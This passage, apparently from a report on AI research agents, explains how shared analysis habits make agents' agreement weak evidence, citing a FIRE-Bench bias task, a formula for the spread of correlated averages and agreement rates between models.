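Agents can agree on a wrong result, and their agreement adds little evidence if they all used the same flawed design. In one *FIRE-Bench* task, the original researchers had measured racial bias in medical predictions by removing every sign of race from patients' notes and then adding back a single label. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race.

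The effect of shared habits on an average is easy to calculate. If *n* results each have a standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With independent results, ten agents reduce the standard deviation to 32% of its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents reduce it only to 74%, and a thousand only to 71%.

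Using different models or personas helps only if it changes the habits of analysis. GPT-6-Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs for a pro-immigration think tank and in 11 of 20 runs with an equivalent anti-immigration request. In a reanalysis of published claims, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agreed in 85% of studies on whether the published effect could be recovered. Given their separate success rates, they would agree in about 58% by chance. Some papers' effects are probably easier to recover, but the models may also share habits that suit some papers and not others.

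Repeating the runs can't distinguish these explanations, because the agents may use the same default every time. A better test is to tell some agents to avoid the usual default, for example by using a different measure of immigration or handling missing answers differently. If the result hardly changes, the default didn't matter. If it changes a lot, the agents agreed earlier because they shared a default, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which choice is right.
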